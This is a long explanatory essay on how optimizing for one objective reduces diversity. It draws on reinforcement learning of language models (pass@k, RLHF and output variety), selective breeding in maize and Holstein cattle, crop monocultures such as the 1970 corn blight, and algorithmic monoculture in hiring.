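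Pass@k can also rise in ordinary runs. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 copies of a small model, saved during training, on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed, but a starting pass@256 of 94.5% leaves little room to detect either gains or losses.

### The theorem that every gain has a price

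Liu argues that the loss is unavoidable. In the paper's model, a policy picks at random from a fixed set of strategies. It uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$. The chance of solving the problem is therefore

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j q_{xj}.$$

Training changes the $w_j$ but not the $q_{xj}$. The main assumption is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Since the $w_j$ add up to 1, using one strategy more means using another less, so the model gets worse at the problems that only the second can solve.

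For example, suppose algebra always solves problems 1 to 3 and never problem 4, while geometry solves only problem 4.

| Policy | Algebra | Geometry | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| After training | 90% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The two policies tie at two attempts, and the starting policy leads from three onwards. Training's gains and losses cancel if problem 4 has three times the weight of each of the others. The weighted total is then $3 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.4 = 3$ before training and $3 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.1 = 3$ afterwards. Liu proves that improving pass@1 without hurting any problem is impossible exactly when there are positive weights like these that make all strategies equally good.

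A loss on one problem doesn't always make the pass@k curves cross. To show that they cross, Liu needs a second assumption, that the problems hardest for the starting model can be solved only by strategies with below-average success overall. Geometry meets this condition because it solves only a quarter of the problems, which is below the starting pass@1 of 0.55. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases where both assumptions held and in none of the 400 where the second one failed.

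The theorem has several exceptions. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, using it more costs nothing. A good all-round strategy can be enough even when every strategy is the best at something. Suppose three strategies have these success rates:

| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 100% |

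A policy that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time, respectively. Switching entirely to strategy 3 gives 96%, 96% and 100%, so pass@1 rises by 17 points and the success rate doesn't fall on any problem. The loss also disappears if the model has a separate policy for each problem and training follows the exact gradient, because improving on one problem then doesn't affect the others.

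Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this follows largely from the assumption that strategies never improve. Yang's comparisons suggest that real strategies do improve. In 26 pairs of right and wrong answers, the starting model's attempts always included the step that made the trained model's answer right. In 17 of those pairs, the starting model's wrong answers stated the step but didn't carry it through. If training doubles how often geometry works, the model can use geometry half as often and still solve problem 4 at the same rate.

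Nobody has shown that a real language model's strategies are as specialized as the theorem requires. Yuan and colleagues raised pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems from 28.5% to 37.1% with no fall in pass@256, though GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6%. The theorem guarantees only that the pass@$k$ curves cross at some large enough $k$, so they could still cross beyond 256 attempts, but a crossing at a million attempts would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

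*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) introduces a task where narrowing clearly reduces a model's ability. A small model had to find a route through a network to one of two targets, and each training network had several valid routes, some shorter than others. The paper compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given one of the model's correct answers and uses it to score the model's other answers token by token. Common routes supply most of the examples, so the copy gives higher scores to answers that resemble those routes. The best policy under this method can therefore favour common correct answers more than the starting policy did.

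The self-distilled models had good pass@1 on new networks but gained little from extra attempts. They failed completely when the routes to one of the two targets were broken and success required the alternatives.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, which shows that heavy training doesn't confine a model to familiar results. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

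These proofs don't show whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, because they come from a whole system that includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and whatever search the model used. To isolate the effect of one stage, someone would have to test the model from before and after that stage on the same problems, with the same number of attempts.

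In long proofs, better reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about $10^{-30}$, so no realistic number of attempts would succeed. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.6%, and a few hundred attempts will probably be enough. In practice, the model can now prove something it couldn't before, even though it may already have been able to produce every step.

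### Variety in open-ended writing

Stories and poems have no list of correct answers, so researchers can't use pass@k and instead measure how much the texts differ. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt.

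More recent measurements also show less variety after training, including those Karouzos and colleagues made of Olmo 3's stories. But preference training isn't the only cause, since most of the narrowing in Parikh's one-word test happened earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

Human taste may still be part of the explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. Raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable, which suggests that they favour familiar text. Suppose this preference adds $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward for answer $y$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for equally good answers becomes

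$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Without the reward's bias toward common answers, two equally good answers at a ratio of 5 to 3 would stay at that ratio. With this bias, the ratio becomes 25 to 9 if $\alpha = \beta$, and a weaker penalty makes it more extreme. The narrowing in this case comes from the bias, even if people would be happy with either answer.

Zhang and colleagues use a prompt to recover some of the lost diversity. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for a single joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. When they tested a family of open models on poems after preference training, the new prompt retained about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for direct requests.

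The model can still write the poems that the prompt recovers, so training changed what it writes by default without removing that ability. The remaining third is harder to interpret, since the model may have lost that variety or may need a different prompt. When the prompt asks for several poems at once, the model can also use the earlier ones as context and avoid repeating them, so the method may not reproduce the base model's distribution.

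Prompting is less likely to recover a rare correct answer to a maths problem than an unusual poem. A user can ask for an unusual poem without knowing what will be in it, but asking for an unusual proof doesn't specify which unusual step will work. Zhou predicts that sampling more randomly won't help either once training has pushed the answer's probability close to zero, but hasn't tested this.

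## Selective breeding: gain now against variation later

Training that improves a language model's first answer can make it perform worse when it gets hundreds of attempts. Breeders face a similar conflict across generations, because choosing the parents that most improve the next generation can limit how much later generations improve. They have a theory that quantifies this conflict and more than a century of records to test it against.

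### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict one generation's progress with the equation

$$R = h^2 S.$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's, and $R$ is how far their offspring's average is above it. Heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from gene effects that add up, which parents pass on reliably. If heritability is zero, even severe selection doesn't raise the offspring's average. $S$ is averaged over the two sexes, so a plant breeder who picks the best mothers but lets any pollen reach them gets half the response (University of Washington lecture notes, 2020).

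Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 10 units. The best 20% of animals average 14 units above the mean, so their offspring average 5.0 units above it. The best 5% average 20.6 units above the mean, and their offspring average 7.4 units above it.

A population bred from fewer parents also loses more variation to genetic drift. Animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population loses on average a fraction $1/(2N_e)$ of its genetic variation per generation, where $N_e$ is the effective population size, which can be far smaller than the number of animals. With $N_m$ males and $N_f$ females, $N_e$ is about $4N_mN_f/(N_m+N_f)$, so 1,000 cows bred to 10 bulls have an effective size of about 40.

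### Robertson's limit

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how much total progress a breeder can get from the variation present at the start. Lecture notes from ICTS (2024), a research centre in Bangalore, give a short derivation. If selection stays equally strong, each generation's response is proportional to the genetic variation that remains. The total is therefore

$$R_1\left[1 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right)^2 + \dots\right] = 2N_eR_1,$$

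where $R_1$ is the first generation's response. Half of this total arrives within about $1.4N_e$ generations.

*Long-term Response*, a textbook chapter, concludes that a breeder who wants the greatest eventual response should keep half the population as parents each generation. If the breeder measures a fixed number of animals and keeps a share $p$, the effective population size $N_e$ is proportional to $p$. The first generation's response $R_1$ is proportional to $i$, the parents' superiority in standard deviations. The limit on total response is therefore proportional to $p \times i$. For a trait that follows a bell curve, this product equals the height of the curve at the cutoff, which is greatest when the cutoff is at the mean and half the animals are kept.

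The table continues the example, with 200 animals measured per generation and every chosen parent contributing equally.

| Share kept | Parents | Gain in generation 1 | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 7.4 | 60 | 137 | 148 | 149 |
| 20% | 40 | 5.0 | 48 | 188 | 289 | 403 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.9 | 28 | 127 | 226 | 574 |
| 80% | 160 | 1.3 | 12 | 58 | 108 | 403 |

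The harshest scheme stays ahead of the 50% scheme for 55 generations, which for cattle is well over a century. Keeping 20% stays ahead for about 210 generations. A breeder who cares about the next few decades therefore has good reason to select much harder than the theoretical optimum. The optimum also depends on which resource is limited. According to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* (2013), the best share to keep is 27% if the total number of animals over the whole programme is fixed and the breeder raises the same number in each generation.

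Robertson's result assumes that very many genes affect the trait, that their effects add up, and that each effect is so small that selection barely changes how common any one variant is. It also leaves out new mutations. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* notes that the total can be well above $2N_eR_1$ when some gene variants mask others.

Total gain is lower when additive genes have larger effects, because selection itself uses up variation. In *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, Hill and Rasbash (1986) model a trait with the same heritability of 0.36 and 200 genes of unequal effect. With an effective size of 50 or more, almost every useful variant spreads through the whole population, so a larger population would hardly help. Progress stops about 8 standard deviations above the starting mean, whereas Robertson's formula would allow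 60 at an effective size of 50.

The theory is more accurate over shorter periods. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares the theory's predictions with selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies that ran for 50 generations. The responses were only about 10% to 20% below the predictions, although the traits were unlikely to be purely additive.

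### A century of selection on maize

The longest test began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when the chemist Cyril Hopkins measured 163 ears of Burr's White maize. He started four strains, and he and his successors selected them for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that they kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment, most recently 12 of 60.

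These populations were narrow. Heller (2018) reports in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* that by the 17th generation, all the plants in each strain descended from a single founding ear on the mother's side. Pollen from other plants made the bottleneck less severe than this maternal ancestry suggests. But Dudley reports that inbreeding had passed 0.8 in every strain by generation 70, on a scale where 1 means that no original variation remains. An effective population size of about 22 would produce that much inbreeding over 70 generations.

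Oil in the high-oil strain nonetheless rose from 4.7% of the kernel to about 22% after 100 generations, a gain of roughly 40 standard deviations of the original population. Protein in the high-protein strain rose from 11% to about 30%. The low strains stopped responding much earlier. The low-oil strain had almost no oil left, and both low strains germinated poorly.

The high-oil strain gained about 0.22 percentage points per generation at first. For an effective population size of 22, Robertson's limit would be around 10 points, but the strain gained more than 17. The comparison is rough, because the selection methods changed over the years and the early rate is uncertain, but it still suggests that something added to the variation that selection could use.

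Part of the explanation is that many genes affect oil content. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil strains in which at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference, none accounting for more than 2% of it. Dudley estimates that the variants for high oil and high protein originally had average frequencies of only 20% to 24%. A gene contributes most variation when its two variants are equally common, so selection that raises a variant from 20% to 50% increases that gene's contribution by 56%. Entropy can rise early in selection for the same reason when the fittest types start out rare.

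New mutations probably helped too. *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* lists selected populations that carried genes of large effect that researchers hadn't found in the source population, and highly inbred populations that responded to selection. In a separate maize experiment, *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* reports that selection on nearly uniform lines changed their flowering time within a few generations. One variant already present had a large effect, and a steady supply of new mutations probably caused much of the remaining change.

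Dudley also considers interactions between genes. A variant with no effect in one genetic background may have a large effect in another, so selection can expose hidden differences. Crosses between high-oil and low-oil plants often had less oil than the average of their parents, which fits this idea. Fertilizer also contributed to the protein strain's progress. The strain's gain per generation rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points after the researchers began adding nitrogen in generation 53. Hopkins started only one strain of each kind, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

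Protein in the high-protein strain has since stopped rising. Heller found no upward trend between 1978 and 2017, but the plants varied as much as ever. When researchers took plants from generation 100 and selected for *low* protein, protein fell in both new lines, faster than in the strain still selected for high protein. An accidental cross may have exaggerated the fall in one of them. Protein therefore stopped rising before the variation ran out, possibly because of the kernel's physiology.

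Fu (2015), in *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding*, cites an analysis of DNA markers, which are places in the genome where plants can differ. The high-protein strain lost 36% of its remaining marker variation between generations 65 and 91. Dudley reports no significant change in genetic variation for protein over nearly the same period, so variation in the selected trait can last while variation across the genome shrinks.

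### Milk yield and fertility in Holsteins

Almost all Holstein bulls now belong to two male lines, but effective population size is a better guide to how fast the breed as a whole is losing variation. Bayode Makanjuola and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the effective size was between 43 and 66 for North American Holsteins, depending on the method, although the breed has millions of cows. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its remaining variation per generation.

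Generations have also become much shorter. Since 2009, American breeders have used genomic selection, which predicts a calf's merit from its DNA, so they no longer have to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk. In 2016 Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported that the average age at which bulls fathered the next generation of bulls had fallen from about seven years to under two and a half. Yearly genetic progress in milk, fat and protein had risen by 50% to 100%.

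The same change speeds up inbreeding. A loss of 1% per generation amounts to 0.2% per year when generations last five years and 0.4% per year when they last two and a half. Pedigree records suggest that average inbreeding in American Holsteins rose from roughly 6% in calves born around 2010 to roughly 9% in those born in the early 2020s, a faster rise than in the decade before.

Selecting mainly for milk also reduced fertility, for a reason that has little to do with lost variation. Some of the genes that increase milk yield make cows less fertile. The share of cows that conceived at first insemination fell from about 65% in 1951 to 40% in 1996, according to a 2001 review by Matthew Lucy. Larger herds and changes in management were partly responsible, but the breed's genetic merit for fertility also fell while breeders were giving that trait little or no weight.

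In 2003 the main American breeding index began to include the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters. Genetic merit for fertility stopped falling, and García-Ruiz and colleagues found that it improved quickly once genomic selection made this weakly inherited trait easier to predict. It is still below its level in the 1960s, and it could recover only because the breed still had genetic variation in fertility. Adding a neglected trait to the objective can reverse its decline if selection hasn't yet eliminated the necessary variants.

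### Optimal contribution selection

A breeder can slow inbreeding by using more bulls, but this sacrifices progress if the extra bulls are poor or brothers of the best one. Close relatives often have similar scores, so selection by score tends to pick them together and lowers the effective population size further. *Impact of selection on effective population size* traces the problem of balancing strong selection against this loss back to Robertson.

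Theo Meuwissen published a widely used solution in 1997, now called optimal contribution selection. Instead of choosing which animals to keep, it decides what share of the next generation each should produce. If animal $j$ has genetic merit $g_j$ and contributes a share $c_j$, the method maximizes

$$\sum_j c_jg_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}c_jc_kA_{jk} \le K.$$

$A_{jk}$ measures how closely animals $j$ and $k$ are related. It is 1 for an animal with itself, 0.5 for full brothers and 0 for unrelated animals, if none is inbred. The left side of the constraint is the average kinship of the selected group, and $K$ is the highest value the breeder will accept.

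Suppose bulls A and B are full brothers with merits of 10 and 9, and C is an unrelated bull with a merit of 6.

| Plan | A | B | C | Average merit | Average kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best bull only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| Two best bulls equally | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.5 | 0.38 |
| A and C | 72% | 0% | 28% | 8.9 | 0.30 |
| Optimal contributions for $K = 0.30$ | 58% | 29% | 14% | 9.2 | 0.30 |
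| All three equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.3 | 0.22 |

A plan that uses only the two brothers can't reduce average kinship below 0.375. The optimal plan reaches 0.30 by giving C a small share, and still has higher average merit than the plan that uses only A and C. C gets a share because it is unlike the others, much as MAP-Elites keeps a slow robot if its cell is otherwise empty. However, C would get no share if its merit were low enough.

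The method works only if someone controls the matings or can persuade farmers to cooperate. A farmer who uses the best bull gets better calves, but the loss of variation harms everyone who owns animals of that breed. Limiting average kinship also doesn't guarantee that any particular rare variant will survive.

### Diversity in modern crops

Crop breeders also select hard, but van de Wouw, van Hintum and colleagues (2010) found no steady loss of diversity when they combined 44 published studies in *Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars*. Trends were similar in wheat, other field crops and different regions. Diversity was about 6% lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, then recovered. *Breeders not so bad after all* quotes part of their explanation, that breeders made more use of wild relatives and, more recently, of synthetic wheats, which they make by crossing wheat's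 ancestors again.

These studies compare varieties that breeders released, so they provide little evidence about the earlier period when farmers replaced traditional local varieties with modern ones. Fu cites a review, also led by van de Wouw, which concluded that this replacement did reduce diversity.

Fu is also sceptical of the studies themselves. Many pooled varieties from separate breeding programmes or countries, which can hide a loss within each programme. Others sampled varieties unevenly or didn't test whether the changes were larger than chance would produce. Studies that followed particular programmes often found losses. Two maize populations lost about 40% of their original marker variation over 12 generations of selection. In Canadian wheat, *Genome-wide reduction of genetic diversity in wheat breeding* compared the 20 earliest varieties with the 20 most recent. Of the gene variants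 it tracked, 44% had been lost and 18% were new. Total variation was 17% lower.

But wheat doesn't show the same trend everywhere. *Genetic Diversity Revealed by Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Markers* found that genetic diversity in a worldwide collection of durum wheat fell between 1930 and 1980 and rose between 1981 and 2009. Metakovsky, Melnik and colleagues (2024) report that diversity in one group of wheat proteins was high and stable throughout the 20th century (*How Important Are Genetic Diversity and Cultivar Uniformity in Wheat?*).

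Fu's simulations suggest that the method of breeding matters more than the strength of selection. They covered 5,000 genes, only 20 of which affected the selected trait, under several mating plans. Repeated self-fertilization removed almost all variation within the breeding plants after seven generations. Mating half-siblings improved the trait more and preserved more variation. The losses didn't depend directly on how the 20 genes acted, and were similar even when those genes had no effect on the trait. Most of the loss in these simulations must therefore have come from inbreeding and small populations, which breeders can change without abandoning their objective.

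Dutch greenhouse tomatoes are the clearest case of diversity recovering. Schouten, Tikunov and colleagues (2019), in *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands*, analysed 90 varieties released between 1950 and 2016, roughly equal numbers from each decade. For each of 7,661 genetic markers, they calculated the chance that two random draws from the same decade differ. The average was low in the 1950s and even lower in the 1960s, then rose to about eight times its 1960s level.

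The first increase began in the 1970s, when growers were under pressure to use fewer pesticides. Breeders crossed tomatoes with wild relatives to bring in genes for disease resistance, and large stretches of neighbouring DNA came with those genes. In Merlice, a 2013 variety, a piece of wild DNA that carries resistance to tomato mosaic virus makes up 79% of one chromosome. Across the varieties, about 28% of the genome now differs from what was standard in the 1950s and 1960s.

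Complaints about taste led to the second increase. Around 1990, German newspapers and broadcasters mocked watery Dutch tomatoes as *Wasserbomben* (water bombs), and exports to Germany collapsed. Breeders had concentrated on yield and resistance, but they now worked on flavour, size, shape and colour too. Before 1980, most varieties had fruit of 50 to 100 grams. Later varieties ranged from cherry tomatoes under 25 grams to fruit of up to 300 grams, with more varied aromas. Once buyers wanted several kinds of tomato, cherry varieties no longer had to compete with large ones on yield.

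The eightfold rise should be read with care because it starts from an unusually low point and counts all wild DNA, including stretches that may be useless. Selection can also make an imported gene nearly universal. The piece of wild DNA that carries the virus resistance was in 58% of new varieties in the 1970s and 93% in the 2010s, so the chance that two varieties differ in whether they carry it fell from 0.49 to 0.13. The tomatoes are still a good counterexample to the idea that breeding always narrows a crop, but breeders had to bring in new genes from wild plants to restore the variation, which hadn't returned through further selection among the old varieties.

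Even a new breeding goal can reduce a crop's genetic diversity if few plants have the desired trait. Rapeseed breeders wanted oil with less erucic acid and seeds with fewer bitter compounds called glucosinolates. *Exploring and Harnessing Haplotype Diversity to Improve Yield Stability in Crops* (Qian, Hickey and colleagues, 2017) reports that breeders got these traits from two donor plants. Large blocks of the donors' DNA then spread through the main breeding populations worldwide, and at least one block carries genes that seem to reduce photosynthesis and oil production under some kinds of stress.

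## Monocultures and shared failure

A region's crops can become uniform even if nobody wants them to. Suppose 1,000 farmers read the same trial results, which show that one wheat variety yields 2% more than the next best. Each farmer gains by planting it, so they all do. A farmer who worries about disease could plant the other variety, but she would harvest about 2% less every year to guard against an outbreak that may never happen. A diseased field can also infect her neighbours' fields, but she has no reason to take that into account. Like a breeder, the farmers are selecting for a single objective, and the result is a monoculture.

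### Ten fields

Suppose a region has ten fields and each fails one year in ten. If they grow unrelated crops, the failures may be independent, but if they all grow the same variety, one disease may destroy all ten.

| Fields that fail in a year | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 90% |
| One or two | 58.1% | 0% |
| Three or four | 6.9% | 0% |
| Five to nine | 0.2% | 0% |
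| All ten | 0.00000001% | 10% |

The region loses an average of one field a year in both cases. If the failures are shared, it loses every field one year in ten and none in the other nine. If they are independent, it loses every field about once in ten billion years.

Most real cases fall in between. If each of $n$ fields fails with probability $p$ and any two failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the share lost is

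$$p(1-p)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

Adding fields shrinks only the second term. If failures are independent, going from 10 fields to 1,000 cuts the standard deviation of the loss from 9.5 percentage points to 0.9, but if they have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only from 18.2 to 16.5.

With a contagious disease, uniformity can also raise the average loss. An outbreak grows only if each infected plant infects more than one other on average. If spores from each infected plant reach five others and all five are susceptible, the outbreak grows fivefold at each step. If only one plant in ten is susceptible, each infected plant infects half a plant on average, and the outbreak dies out.

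### The corn blight of 1970

By the end of the 1930s, all the maize in the American Corn Belt was hybrid, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Seed companies make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines. They have to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, which at first meant removing the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Texas (T) cytoplasm made this unnecessary because its genes make the plant's pollen sterile. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it carries a few genes that a plant inherits from its mother.

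Seed companies adopted T cytoplasm widely from the early 1960s because it made seed cheaper to produce. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of American maize had it in 1970. This uniformity was easy to overlook because companies bred their hybrids from many different inbred lines. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes Art Hooker, a University of Illinois scientist, who wrote that spring that the hybrids therefore varied genetically. But they varied in their nuclear genes, and most still shared the cytoplasm that made them vulnerable.

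Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had been a minor problem in the United States before the arrival of a new race of the fungus that was especially destructive to plants with T cytoplasm. According to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017), researchers discovered this race in the Philippines in 1961, and it appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. From late February to June 1970, it spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama and other southeastern states. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores north, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Drought held it back in the western Corn Belt.

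The harvest came in about 700 million bushels below the forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of roughly 15%. Bauer points out that this figure includes damage from the drought, so the blight alone destroyed somewhat less. AgWeb's figure of 25% does not match the other estimates. Some fields lost nearly their whole crop.

The crop recovered quickly. Companies went back to removing tassels by hand, and growers planted more of the resistant seed in 1971 than anyone had expected. The resistant hybrids didn't perform as well as the old ones, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, but they protected the crop. The weather helped even more. The fungus had survived the winter and appeared earlier than in 1970, but a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed it. In late August, only about 5% of the monitored Corn Belt acreage was severely infected,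 and the country had record maize yields.

The companies could switch back because they still had normal cytoplasm. A male-sterile line can't pollinate itself, so breeders keep a fertile version with the same nuclear genes and normal cytoplasm. Normal cytoplasm had therefore disappeared from most fields but not from breeders' stocks. By contrast, breeders can restore a lost Holstein line only if someone has frozen its semen.

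*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky and unusual result of a useful technology, rather than the blunder by breeders that textbooks often describe. Don Duvick, the chief maize breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders hadn't known about the susceptibility. That is a fair defence of adopting T cytoplasm, but a weaker defence of continuing to expand its use after the discovery in the Philippines. A company that suspected a problem and gave up T cytoplasm would have had to pay for hand labour that its competitors didn't need.

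The blight destroyed more calories than the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, according to an article quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*. Americans didn't starve, because most of the maize was animal feed and the country had other grain. In Ireland, about three million people lived mainly on potatoes, and many of those potatoes were a single variety called the Lumper. Farmers propagated it from tubers, so it was almost genetically identical from field to field. About a million people died. But potato blight destroyed a larger share of the 1845 crop in Belgium, where far fewer people died, so poverty and government policy mattered as well as uniformity.

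Bananas show that a monoculture can also fail slowly. Exporters relied on one clone, Gros Michel, and over the first half of the 20th century a soil fungus made plantation after plantation unusable. Exporters then switched to Cavendish, which resisted that strain of the fungus but is also a clone. Another strain now kills Cavendish and had reached Colombia by 2019.

### Mixtures in fields and forests

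The best-known test of mixing varieties took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China. Farmers there grew glutinous rice, which sells for a high price but is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. Youyong Zhu and colleagues had thousands of farmers plant rows of it between rows of more resistant hybrid rice, on 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 in 1999. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) reported that blast on the glutinous plants was 94% less severe than in monocultures and that these plants yielded 89% more. Farmers would have needed about 1.18 hectares of separate fields to grow what one mixed hectare produced. By the end of the project, they had stopped spraying fungicide.

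This was close to an ideal case, since one disease did most of the damage and the two kinds of rice differed greatly in resistance. The typical gain is much smaller. In 2018, Emily Reiss and Laurie Drinkwater combined 91 studies of variety mixtures in several crops and found that mixtures yielded 2.2% more on average than the same varieties grown separately.

Mixing species has a larger effect in grassland. David Tilman, who predicted which alga would win in the competition experiments, sowed plots in Minnesota with between 1 and 16 species. After seven years, the 16-species plots had 2.7 times the biomass of the average monoculture, and many of the more diverse plots had more biomass than the best monoculture. It is unusual for a mixture to beat the best monoculture. Bradley Cardinale and colleagues (2007) found in 44 experiments that mixtures averaged 1.7 times the biomass of monocultures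 but beat the most productive single species in only 12% of experiments. The advantage grew with time, so short experiments may understate it.

A mixture can yield more than the average monoculture but less than the best one. If three species yield 10, 8 and 3 tonnes when grown alone, their average is 7. A mixture that yields 9 tonnes beats that average by 29%, but a farmer who knows which species is best would get 10 tonnes by growing it alone.

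The same gap appears in planted forests. In a large experiment in southeastern China, Yuanyuan Huang and colleagues (2018) found that after eight years, plots with 16 tree species had stored more than twice as much carbon as the average monoculture, but about as much as monocultures of two commercial species. Emily Warner and colleagues (2023) combined results from many young plantations and found that mixed forests stored 70% more carbon above ground than the average monoculture. They also stored 25% more than the best monoculture, but that difference was not statistically significant.

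Chunjie Li and colleagues (2023) compared fields planted with two food crop species to fields planted with only the more productive of the two. The mixed fields produced about 4% less grain and 4% fewer calories, but a similar or larger amount of protein.

Mixtures have a larger advantage in bad years. Forest Isbell and colleagues (2015) combined 46 grassland experiments and found that unusually wet or dry years changed productivity by about 50% in plots with one or two species and about 25% in plots with 16 to 32. A farmer can choose the best monoculture only by knowing in advance which one it will be. In 1970, the maize with the best record had T cytoplasm, which made it susceptible to that year's southern corn leaf blight.

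Even so, uniform crops have fed far more people per hectare than the varied ones they replaced. American farmers harvested about 26 bushels of maize per acre before hybrids and 71.7 in 1970, despite the blight. Hybrids, fertilizer and machinery all contributed to the increase, and none required every company to use the same cytoplasm. But a country that had kept the old varieties to avoid an epidemic would have harvested less maize every year than the United States did in its worst year of blight.

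### Two firms and one ranking

In farming, the harm from a monoculture usually appears when something unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture in hiring can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if everyone has adopted a more accurate method.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

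Suppose only one of three applicants is any good. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If this factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.22 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the good applicant first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 60.5% of the time.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
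|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Evaluator | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Algorithm | Evaluator | 46.5% | 43.0% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 43.9% | 43.9% | 87.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Both then do worse than if neither had adopted it. With a shared ranking, they miss the good applicant whenever the algorithm puts her last, which happens 12.3% of the time. An evaluator puts her last more often, 14.3% of the time, but two independent evaluators both pass her over only 11.6% of the time.

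The harm occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. In this example, the algorithm has to rank her first between 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. If it is less accurate, only one firm adopts it, and if it is more accurate, sharing it beats using two evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. If the two rankings disagree about the top applicant, a firm's own first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of error don't. In one, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 applicants, the second firm can gain from using the same ranking as the first.

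The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, total welfare is about 4% lower than with human evaluators, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. That limit doesn't apply to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

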